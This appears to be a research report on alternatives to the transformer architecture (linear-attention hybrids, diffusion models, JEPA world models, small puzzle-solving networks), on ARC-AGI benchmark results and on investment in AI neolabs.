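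The newest version of Mamba is better than other linear designs, but its developers have published results mainly for small models. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, 2026) reports that at 1.5 billion parameters the model's average accuracy was 0.6 percentage points higher than Gated DeltaNet's, or 1.8 points higher in an enlarged variant. The model also matched Mamba-2's prediction error with a memory half the size. The paper presents the design mainly as a way to reduce the cost of running a model.

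### Modern recurrent networks

RWKV and xLSTM revive the recurrent network, the family that includes the LSTM. Older recurrent networks had to process training text one token at a time, which left most of a graphics chip idle. RWKV and most of xLSTM's layers use simpler updates that chips can calculate for many tokens at once. xLSTM also gives the LSTM a table-shaped memory, with gates that control what enters and what fades. The update formulas of RWKV and xLSTM are close to those of linear attention, so the distinction between families is now partly historical.

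The difference between these networks and models that keep some attention shows up on long texts. Chen and colleagues collected published scores on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts.

| Model | Design | RULER score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | Linear and full attention | 94.7 |
| Jamba-1.5-Large | Mamba and full attention | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Transformer | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-Next | Linear and full attention | 91.8 |
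| Kimi Linear | Linear and latent attention | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | 77 |
| xLSTM 7B | Recurrent, no attention | About 20 |

The models differ in size, and some developers tested with longer texts than others, so small gaps mean little. The gap between xLSTM and Llama, which are similar in size, is too large for these differences to explain.

The largest RWKV model in Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues' study has 72 billion parameters, but its developers made it from a transformer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They replaced the attention with RWKV layers and trained the model further on about 600 million tokens. It averaged 79.3 on six standard tests, compared with 80.1 for the original.

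Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues then tried a much cruder method. They kept the original transformer unchanged but let each token attend only to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent ones. Transformers tend to put unneeded attention on the first few tokens and break down without them. This version needed no training and scored 79.8. It had the best average for nine of 11 transformers, though one of the nine is doubtful because its printed scores match the original model's on every test.

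That result reflects the tests as much as it reflects RWKV. A model that can look back only 60 tokens still scores 99% as well as the original, so these tests barely require long memory. The results were very different on mathematical word problems, where the model writes out its working.

| Version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (Instruct) | Word problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original transformer | 75.1% |
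| Attention to 512 tokens | 52.8% |
| RWKV conversion | 44.1% |
| Attention to 64 tokens | 0.0% |

Converted models are a poor guide to how well RWKV could perform if developers trained it from scratch at this size. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues accept that linear designs need training from scratch or long retraining to show their benefits. They also left out hybrid designs that keep some full-attention layers, the approach most developers have taken.

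### Writing many words at once

Diffusion language models work on a whole passage at once. They start with blanks or random tokens and fill in or correct many of them in each of several rounds.

An ordinary model writes 1,000 tokens by making 1,000 passes through the network, one after another. A diffusion model that needed only 50 passes could produce the same passage much sooner. But each pass would process all 1,000 tokens, for a total of 50,000 token calculations compared with 1,000. Diffusion can therefore save time, but it uses more computing unless it needs few passes or reuses earlier work.

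The largest of these models in the recent literature is *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), from Ant Group and several Chinese universities. It has 100 billion parameters, far more than the largest attention-free models. It is harder to compare fairly with an ordinary model, because a diffusion model's training error measures how well it restores missing tokens, while an ordinary model's measures how well it predicts the next one. Developers therefore have to compare finished models on benchmarks, where differences in data and later training also affect the results.

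Most diffusion language models use a transformer as their network and change only what it is trained to do, so diffusion is not really an alternative to the transformer. As of 2026, the flagship open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba still generate text from left to right.

### Keeping a few attention layers

Hybrids put a few attention layers among many that need less computation. AI21 Labs' Jamba and Nvidia's Nemotron-H both combine Mamba with attention. Chen and colleagues examined 140 designs released from July 2023 to May 2026 and counted 61 hybrids. In the median hybrid, one layer in six uses attention over the whole text. In 57% of hybrids, the share is between one in twelve and one in four.

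| Hybrid | Total and active parameters | Cheaper layers | Layers with attention over the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 48 billion, 3 billion | Kimi Delta Attention | 7 of 27 |
| Qwen3.5, largest version | 397 billion, 17 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 15 of 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93 |

The layer counts for Qwen3.5 come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Newer hybrids include Nemotron 3 Super and Olmo Hybrid, both cited in *HydraHead* (2026).

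The strongest like-for-like evidence for a hybrid comes from *Kimi Linear*. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the hybrid with a version that used latent attention in every layer, training both with the same recipe. They report that the hybrid did better on every task they tried, including after reinforcement learning. It also stored up to 75% less data for each text, about the saving expected if 20 of its 27 layers stopped keeping an entry for every token. On texts of a million tokens, it generated output up to six times as fast. However, the models activated only 3 billion parameters per token, and Moonshot, which developed the hybrid, ran the comparison itself.

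The attention layers in these hybrid models seem to handle exact recall. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which production hybrids could no longer retrieve anything after researchers switched off their attention layers. The layers that use less compute still do more than store a summary. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that linear attention helps build the query, and full attention then looks up the answer.

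Researchers also converted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a series of Mamba-2 models that kept different shares of the original attention layers. According to Chen and colleagues, the score on a conversation test rose from 5.64 with no attention to 7.32 with half the attention layers. On a second test, the half-attention version scored 26.8, compared with 22.9 for the original model. This was a conversion too, so the extra training may explain some of the gain.

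Several hybrid developers built on the same earlier work, so the similar proportions across companies do not show that each company found them independently. AliceAI's developers, for example, use Moonshot's form of linear attention and the same three-to-one ratio. Moonshot's form extends Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses. The 61 designs therefore represent fewer than 61 independent searches.

### Why MiniMax went back

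MiniMax used a hybrid of linear and full attention in MiniMax-Text-01 and its successor M1. For M2, released in October 2025, it returned to full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) explained the decision in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, a post giving the views of Haohai Sun, M2's pretraining lead.

At first, the hybrid seemed to be an improvement with no drawbacks, matching full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time and in small-scale tests. At a larger scale, it was clearly weaker at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several pieces of information. The team devised measures of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. They did not know whether this would hold in a still larger model, because they had not run those experiments.

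M1 had also run into serious errors during reinforcement learning because linear attention is more sensitive to rounding. On harder tasks, it took far more computing to tell whether a difference between two designs was due to chance. And because the training data kept changing, an experiment on last month's data might have the opposite result if repeated on today's.

MiniMax also doubted that linear attention would deliver the promised savings. It should become more efficient than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but the software was less mature, and much of a chip's capacity would go unused while it waited for data from memory. Two techniques that make ordinary models cheap to run were also harder to use, because a model with linear attention overwrites its memory at every token and can't go back to an earlier state. Prefix caching reuses stored calculations when a request begins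 with text the model has already processed. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together.

The company had also tried sliding windows, converting a model partway through pretraining. Performance fell noticeably as texts got longer. Its explanation was that the parts of the network that look things up form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them.

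Within a week of MiniMax's explanation, Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear beat full attention. The two results are compatible because Moonshot used a newer form of linear attention and ran only a small comparison, whereas MiniMax said the trouble appeared only at scale. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a hybrid with about ten times as many active parameters as M2. M2 has 9.8 billion, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

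K3 addresses some of the problems MiniMax raised. LMSYS says its software saves occasional copies of the memory so that requests with the same opening can share them. For speculative decoding, it stores the inputs of the draft tokens and recalculates only those that the large model accepts, which cuts the extra memory about 32-fold. Kimi reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache. Avoiding rounding errors still takes extra storage. By LMSYS's figures, each number in K3's memory takes four bytes, while each of its weights takes about half a byte.

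MiniMax wrote that it was still working on efficient attention, and never called it a dead end. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), a post by a developer of hybrid models, objected to readers who had concluded otherwise. By May 2026, VentureBeat was reporting that MiniMax's next model, M3, would use sparse attention, so the company chose a form of lookup that needs less computation instead of a fixed-size memory.

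### Cheaper, better or both?

The savings in running cost are well supported, and not only by Moonshot's figures. Chen and colleagues compared models from the same developer and found that Qwen3-Next stores about a tenth as much per token as Qwen3, and IBM's hybrid Granite a fifth as much as the conventional version. LMSYS, which did not design K3, found that the model's memory behaved as expected from its design.

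Linear attention's effect on capability is harder to isolate. Moonshot says that K3 turns training compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. But K3 also has new connections between layers, a different mixture of experts and better training data, and the company has not published how much of the gain comes from linear attention. Measuring that share by comparison with a full-attention K3 would require a second very large training run.

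There is a theoretical reason to expect some gain. Suppose a model has to track a ball hidden under one of five cups while the cups are swapped thousands of times. Attention can look up any swap but keeps no running record of where the ball is. Assuming a widely believed but unproven conjecture in the theory of computation, Chen and colleagues argue that a network with a fixed number of attention layers cannot track the ball through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps unless it writes out intermediate steps. An ordinary state-space model cannot either, but a recurrent layer with a richer update can.

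Chen and colleagues built a task that combined such swaps with a memory test. Only the hybrid solved it in all three training runs, though a purely recurrent network solved it in one. The models had at most 1.1 million parameters. Reasoning models, which write out their steps, can also get around the limit. The paper cites work that found no consistent advantage for hybrids once models reason this way.

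They concede that economics alone can explain the spread of hybrids, with companies choosing the cheapest design that is good enough. In practice, though, lower costs can also let a model do more. A developer that can afford to train and run a model on million-token texts can give it longer tasks, even if the design doesn't improve its ability on short ones.

### Absorbed rather than replaced

K3's developers changed the transformer's attention but kept the rest of the paradigm. Three-quarters of the model's attention layers use linear attention and no longer look up individual tokens. However, K3 still predicts the next token, passes its results through a mixture of experts, and goes through pretraining and reinforcement learning in the usual order, so it would be a stretch to say that linear attention has replaced most of the transformer.

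Even this hybrid has not led the field outright. Its developers ranked it behind two closed models whose designs are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether those models are conventional transformers or also hybrids.

Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed linear attention in 2020, and six years later a model with trillions of parameters used it in most of its layers. Much of the work in between was public, and companies tested the method in stages. This record suggests that frontier developers do consider alternatives, at least those that fit into a single layer. A developer can swap in such a layer, keep most of its software and switch back if the results disappoint, as MiniMax did. An approach that needs a different training goal, different data or different chips can't be tried this way, and would have to be shown to work as a complete system.

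## Could brain-like systems or world models overtake language models?

Some researchers are building systems that train on different data than language models, or that learn to predict something other than the next token. Their best public results are narrow, such as moving objects with a robot arm or solving small visual puzzles, and no such system is known to match a frontier model across a wide range of tasks. Meanwhile, language models have improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to be hard for them.

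### What the critics think is missing

Before Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, he said, according to Transformer, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which he describes in AsiaOne's *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of picking up a coffee mug, which requires accounting for the mug's shape, the hand's motion and the force of contact. He considers this much more complex than predicting the next word.

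François Chollet, a co-founder of the testing organisation ARC Prize, judges a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns new skills, not by how many it already has. In 2025 he wrote in the summary of a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, his laboratory, Ndea, aims to build a system that solves unfamiliar problems by assembling programs from a library of reusable ideas, and adds new ideas to the library as it goes.

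Chollet has also said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents the remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models. Nobody can directly test this claim about herding.

Other critics want AI to learn mainly by acting. A reporter for Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving before she could get a licence, whereas a language model trained on every driving manual still can't drive.

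### Predicting a summary of the scene

LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of input, such as a patch of video. A generative model predicts raw data, such as words or pixels, whereas JEPA predicts the embedding of the missing part of the input, which can leave out unpredictable details. For example, a model that predicts every pixel in a video of a windy garden must guess the position of each leaf, even if all that matters is where the football will land.

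Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the idea to more than a million hours of internet video while at Meta. LeCun was one of the researchers. Training repeats four steps:

1. Software cuts a video clip into small blocks and hides many of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into embeddings.
3. A second network, the predictor, estimates the embeddings of the hidden blocks from the visible ones and from the hidden blocks' positions.
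4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the target embeddings. The training algorithm then adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error.

In symbols, the error is

error = | P(E(x), m) − E′(y) |

Here x is the visible part of the clip, m marks the hidden positions, and y is the whole clip. E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is the slow copy. The copy is there to prevent collapse, in which the encoder produces the same numbers for every video, so the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. The training algorithm therefore sets the weights of E′ to a moving average of E's past weights instead of adjusting them directly.

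This stage teaches the system how scenes tend to change, but not what its own actions do. To teach it that, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The new predictor estimates the next embedding from the current one, the arm's position and a proposed movement.

The robot then plans by searching. The researchers give it a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into an embedding. The program samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and keeps the ones whose results are closest to the goal. It then samples new movements near those, for a total of ten rounds. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

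### What the robot arm could do

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 model that learns by imitating demonstrations. Octo had already been trained on more than a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on the same robot videos they had used for V-JEPA 2.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
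|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

Each figure is an average over the two laboratories, with ten attempts in each. Most of the gaps are too large to be luck, though the one in the fourth row is not. Oddly, the robot did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, even though the first task includes the second. The likely reason is that the researchers did part of the planning for the longer task by supplying two intermediate pictures, one showing the object in the gripper and the next showing it near its destination.

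The team also reported trying several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Prediction errors build up over longer sequences, and in the speed comparison the planner looked only one movement ahead.

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), has much larger ambitions. According to the publication Transformer, the company aims to build a world model that predicts the effects of actions in general, perhaps including abstract ones. Such a system might break a goal like launching a product in a new country into successively smaller steps. V-JEPA 2 supports the first part of this plan by showing that a system can learn about motion mostly by watching, then learn to act from very little robot data. It doesn't show that the same method works for business decisions, where there may be no image of the goal.

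V-JEPA 2 is also small, with about a billion parameters in its largest encoder. The researchers estimated that training it directly on long, high-resolution clips would take one chip about 60 years. Using short, low-resolution clips for most of the run cut this about 8.4-fold, to roughly seven years. At $2.25 an hour, the price used earlier for a newer chip, that would cost about $140,000. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost roughly 3,500 times as much. Nobody is known to have tried JEPA at anything like frontier scale, so its modest range so far is weak evidence about what it could do at that scale.

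### Models that generate a world

The term "world model" also covers systems that produce scenes for people to look at or move through. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the start-up World Labs, says that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn that of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface or how an object responds to force. World Labs' Marble turns text or pictures into three-dimensional scenes. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, presented in August 2025, generates a scene from a written description and updates it in real time as the user moves around. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. Overworld, a small company in Rhode Island, makes game worlds that change as the player interacts with them.

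World models that generate video could also help train robots. A robot could practise in a generated kitchen before entering a real one, and a person could watch the video to check whether the prediction made sense. A JEPA model's prediction is harder to check because it is a list of numbers.

It is less clear whether generating pictures is a good way to plan. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to control the same robot arm. Cosmos had trained on 20 million hours of video, about 20 times as much as V-JEPA 2. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though it considered only a tenth as many options. Cosmos failed every attempt to pick up and place an object, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded 80% of the time with a cup and 50% with a box.

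That result favours LeCun's side, but his colleagues ran the comparison and believed it was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. A team that had spent years adapting video generators for robots might have done better. Faster generation would also reduce Cosmos's disadvantage.

### Learning from experience alone

David Silver led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that play board games. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build systems that learn from their own experience without human data. Frontier developers also use reinforcement learning, but they start with a model pretrained on human writing.

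Much of this work uses temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. The system estimates the value of each situation, takes an action, and corrects the earlier estimate using the later one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values of the old and new situations, r is the reward, γ sets how much future rewards count, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program gives itself a 50% chance of winning, and after the next move its estimate is 60%. With no reward yet, γ at 1 and α at 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 51%. Over millions of games, the final results gradually improve its estimates for the opening moves. Researchers later found that the brain's dopamine system appears to use the same rule.

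The best evidence for the approach is AlphaZero, which predates Silver's company. In 2017 it started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, played against itself, and beat the strongest existing programs. It never studied human games, so human play could not limit its strategies. But board games have exact rules that a computer can simulate very quickly, and they always end with a clear result.

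Outside games, experience is slow to gather and success is often hard to score. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, yet Transformer notes that Waymo's cars still make mistakes that a person would not. A world model could reduce the need for experience by letting the system predict the results of actions before trying them. The two programmes could therefore be parts of one system, as LeCun envisages.

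A company that uses no human data also gives up the most readily available source of knowledge. A system that started from nothing would have to rediscover language or do without it. That might not matter much for a robot hand, but it would matter a great deal for legal work, because law consists largely of what people have written.

### Systems that borrow from the brain

The Thousand Brains Project builds software based on a theory by Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur who turned to neuroscience. In this theory, the cortex contains thousands of similar columns, and each one learns its own model of an object by relating what it senses to where it senses it. The columns then vote on what the object is. The project's published tests mainly involve recognising household objects as a simulated sensor moves over them. Learning from movement may need far less data, but object recognition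 is very different from the work that language models do.

Small puzzle-solving networks have attracted more attention. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient, presented a network with 27 million parameters, known as HRM. It has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, imitating brain processes that run at different speeds. HRM did well on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's test, in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The researchers reported a score of 41%, without any pretraining on text.

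*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how ARC Prize repeated the test on hidden puzzles. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which is impressive for its size, and cost only $1.48 a puzzle. It scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The analysts then changed one part of the system at a time.

| Change to HRM | Effect on its ARC-AGI-1 score on public puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
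| Let the network revise its answer once instead of never | Rises by 13 points |
| Train only on the example pairs from the 400 test puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Use 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Falls by about 4% |

HRM's brain-like hierarchy contributed little to its score, and some of the hierarchy's small advantage may have come from the extra computing it used. HRM scored well mostly because it revised its answers several times and trained on the examples given with each test puzzle, though not on the test answers. It also identified each puzzle by a number used in training, so it could not attempt a new puzzle without more training.

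A still smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, dropped the hierarchy and won first place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model depends on puzzle numbers in the same way, and that its accuracy falls to zero when the number is blank or random. Voting among 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added almost 11 points to its score. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also treats the two-module design as inessential, although its improved version of HRM raised accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%.

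These small networks did demonstrate a useful technique, which is to train on individual puzzles at the time of the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, concludes that this can outperform pretrained models. But the technique works with an ordinary transformer, so a large developer could adopt it without changing its architecture. Language models have since outscored the small networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

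### A test meant to resist scaling

ARC Prize designed its third test to measure abilities it thought language models lacked. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisation wrote that reasoning models did well only in fields where they had enough knowledge and could check their answers exactly. The test therefore consists of small, original games on a 64-by-64 grid. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

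The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. The formula limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level counts for one-fifteenth of the total, so a model that finished only the first level of every game would score at most 6.7%. ARC Prize produced the scores below by running every model on hidden games with the same simple software.

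| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The earliest models barely got through the introductory levels. If Astra had finished every level equally efficiently, its score would mean it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline, but it may have been efficient on some levels and failed others.

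The widely reported score of 99.9% came from OpenAI's own software. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with this software, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The standard score is better for comparing developers, while the higher score shows how much the same model can gain from better memory.

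ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, but a game qualified if at least two of ten testers finished it. The human baseline counts only the players who completed a level, so Astra did better than the typical successful player. Running Astra on the standard test cost about $26,000, or about $475 a game, while human testers earned roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

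### How the critics responded

Chollet had told Fast Company that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's result he said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought forward his AGI forecast. He had changed his mind in public before. In December 2024 he called the results of OpenAI's o3 a "surprising and important step-function increase" (reproduced in Willison, 2024).

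His narrower claim, that pretraining larger models would not be enough, has held up. The big gains on ARC tests came after developers added reinforcement learning and time to reason. But the improved systems were still built around language models. At least for problems like these, the results count against the stronger view that solving unfamiliar problems would require abandoning language models.

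It is less certain whether Astra's ability is general. ARC Prize thinks some models were trained, deliberately or not, on material resembling its first two tests. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the right colour code for a puzzle although the prompt didn't mention it. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games differ from its public ones, which makes such training less useful. But OpenAI could have trained Astra on many invented games, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

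In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus claimed vindication for his long-held view that AI systems need symbolic world models. He pointed to ARC Prize's observation that Astra kept compact, almost algebraic notes on each game, recording the positions of objects, the rules and the next moves. He added that nobody knew how robust this ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

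ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and suggested that people might one day date AGI's creation to about the time of this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

The result is a partial setback for LeCun. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games and planned sequences of moves, so a language model can evidently predict some consequences of its own actions. But the games contain no friction, weight or blurred camera images, and each one pauses until the player's next move, so they give little indication of how well Astra would handle Hebert's coffee mug.

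### Rivals that share the same parts

The alternatives to language models are hard to separate from the mainstream. JEPA changes what the network learns to predict but keeps much of the rest. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers, and they use the same rotary position encoding as language models. The system improved with more data, more parameters and longer training, so it also depends on scaling. The researchers connected it to a language model to answer questions about videos.

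Some frontier developers also work on world models. Meta developed V-JEPA 2 and released its code, and Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build "massive generative models that simulate the world". If world models prove important, the frontier developers will already have relevant work to build on. LeCun's departure from Meta still added an independent research effort, because AMI Labs can put its whole budget into an approach that was one project among many at Meta.

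Language model developers can also adopt outsiders' ideas. ARC Prize points out that step-by-step reasoning began as a way of prompting an existing model from outside, before OpenAI developed it into o1. It expected the same to happen with useful software for ARC-AGI-3, and within months OpenAI's own memory system made a large difference to Astra's score. An outsider may therefore be right about what language models lack, but a language model developer may still be the first to supply it.

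### What would count as a rival

A system not built on a language model could be a serious rival without being able to write essays. A robot that could reliably clean an unfamiliar kitchen would be one, provided that systems built on language models could not do the same job at a similar cost. The comparison has to include the best of those systems. V-JEPA 2's lead over Octo does not settle the matter, because Octo was already a year old when the two were compared.

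The HRM episode suggests two further requirements. Someone other than the inventor should test the system on hidden tasks, then replace the new component with an ordinary transformer and change nothing else. If the score does not drop, the component was not the reason for it. Inventors can run this second check at little expense, and ARC Prize did it within a few months of HRM's release.

The system also has to keep improving as it gets larger, which its developers could check at several sizes, as they would for a new architecture. A world model would have to be judged by its success at tasks rather than its prediction error, and the tasks should vary enough that the developers could not have prepared for each one.

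Finally, an outsider has to compete with the language models that exist when its system is ready. A start-up that scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 would have had 60 times the best frontier model's score. By late July, Claude Opus 5 would have matched it, and in September Astra would have scored twice as high.

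## Are investors now funding the neglected approaches?

If the leading companies neglect a promising method, outside investors have a reason to fund it, because the only company to make it work could earn a great deal. Since 2024, investors have put tens of billions of dollars into neolabs, most of which have little or nothing to sell yet. Only a small part of the money clearly goes to methods that the frontier developers neglect, but the best-funded of the seven labs compared below has not disclosed its method.

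### Why the counts differ

Published counts of neolabs range from 29 to 119, mainly because they include different kinds of company. The Economist's count comes from Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) is a Chinese version of the Leonis Capital report.

| Who counted | What they counted | Labs | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
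| The Economist | Neolabs founded over a two-year period | 29 | $23 billion |
| Radical Ventures | Start-ups, usually led by researchers, that pursue long-term technical breakthroughs | More than 40 | More than $40 billion since 2024 |
| Leonis Capital | A broader group that includes robotics, defence, drug discovery and generative media | 119 | $94.3 billion since 2024 |

All three counts come to between $0.8 billion and $1 billion per lab. Leonis's total is much larger because it includes companies such as Mistral, which already sells language models and reports about $400 million in annual revenue. Even so, only 16 of the 119 labs have disclosed any revenue. In The Economist's narrower group, fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

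Radical Ventures and Leonis Capital are investors, so they benefit if neolabs look like an established category. Radical Ventures backs several of the labs it describes, including World Labs, and ends its report by inviting neolab founders to get in touch.

Radical's figures also show that little of the money goes to general-purpose AI research. Over several years, neolabs that pursue general intelligence have raised $15 billion in total, compared with nearly $400 billion for the frontier labs.

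### What seven labs are betting on

A neolab can differ from the frontier developers by pursuing a new paradigm, training transformers in a new way, or using the same methods with a different business plan. The funding figures below come mostly from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, an article by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Flapping Airplanes' total combines its January 2026 round, which Mint reported, with a later round reported in Ámbito's *Neolabs*. Discovery Loop's figure comes from *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026).

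| Lab and a founder | Raised | What it is trying to do | Type of bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | $8 billion | Build a safe superintelligence by undisclosed methods | Unknown |
| Reflection (Misha Laskin) | $4.6 billion | Release open-weight models | Same methods, different business plan |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | At least $2 billion | Sell models and tools for customising them | Same methods, different business plan |
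| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | $1.2 billion | Automate research, starting with machine learning | Same methods so far, used to search for others |
| Flapping Airplanes (Ben Spector) | $1.2 billion | Train models with less data and computing | New training method, details undisclosed |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | $1.1 billion | Learn from experience without human data | New paradigm |
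| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | $1 billion | Build world models | New paradigm |

Ineffable and AMI Labs, the two clear cases of a new paradigm, have raised about $2.1 billion of the seven labs' $19 billion total, or 11%. The share rises to 53% if Safe Superintelligence is also working on a new paradigm, but that company has told the public very little.

Some of Radical's classifications are debatable. It lists both Reflection and Ineffable as reinforcement learning labs, but Reflection's first model, Beam, is a mixture-of-experts model that went through the usual pretraining before reinforcement learning. It also lists Flapping Airplanes as a developer of energy-based models, which score whole candidate answers instead of writing one token at a time. That would be closer to a new paradigm than the company's public descriptions suggest.

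Discovery Loop is the hardest to classify. Its agents propose a hypothesis, run the experiment, evaluate the result and use what they learned in the next attempt. Dean reported more than 5,000 such improvement loops by December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to automate research, so the idea is not neglected. But Quoc Le, one of the founders, hopes the system will find new AI architectures, according to Soha's *Tiến sĩ người Việt Lê Viết Quốc cùng 3 “bộ não”* (2026). If it does, the company could end up developing an unusual approach despite starting with ordinary methods.

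Smaller labs provide some clearer examples of investors funding neglected approaches. In *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs*, Radical's partners say they think the large developers are unlikely to pursue diffusion language models because their current models are already improving so productively. Inception, which the Stanford professor Stefano Ermon founded to develop diffusion models, announced a $50 million round in November 2025, less than 1% of what Safe Superintelligence has raised.

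### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever argued in his November 2025 interview that AI was returning to an "age of research" after a period of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks companies now need new ideas more than they need larger versions of the same model. He said he had some promising ideas to investigate, but did not promise that they would lead to a breakthrough or a product.

The growth in neolab funding shows that some investors find this plausible, or at least worth a bet, but not that scaling has stopped working. Language models have improved a great deal since the interview, partly through reinforcement learning, which developers had to work out and then scale up.

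Safe Superintelligence has also been adding computing power. Nvidia invested $5 billion in the company in July 2026 and gave it priority access to the next generation of Nvidia chips, which the two companies say will increase Safe Superintelligence's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever may need large computers to test his ideas properly, so this does not contradict him. But it suggests that even a lab of about 50 people that puts ideas first needs far more computing power than a university could provide.

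### Money raised and money spent

Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) warned that frontier AI requires huge amounts of computing and a tolerance for prolonged losses, which favours Google, Microsoft and Meta. The gap between neolabs and large companies is easy to misjudge because neolabs usually announce the total they have raised, while large companies report annual spending.

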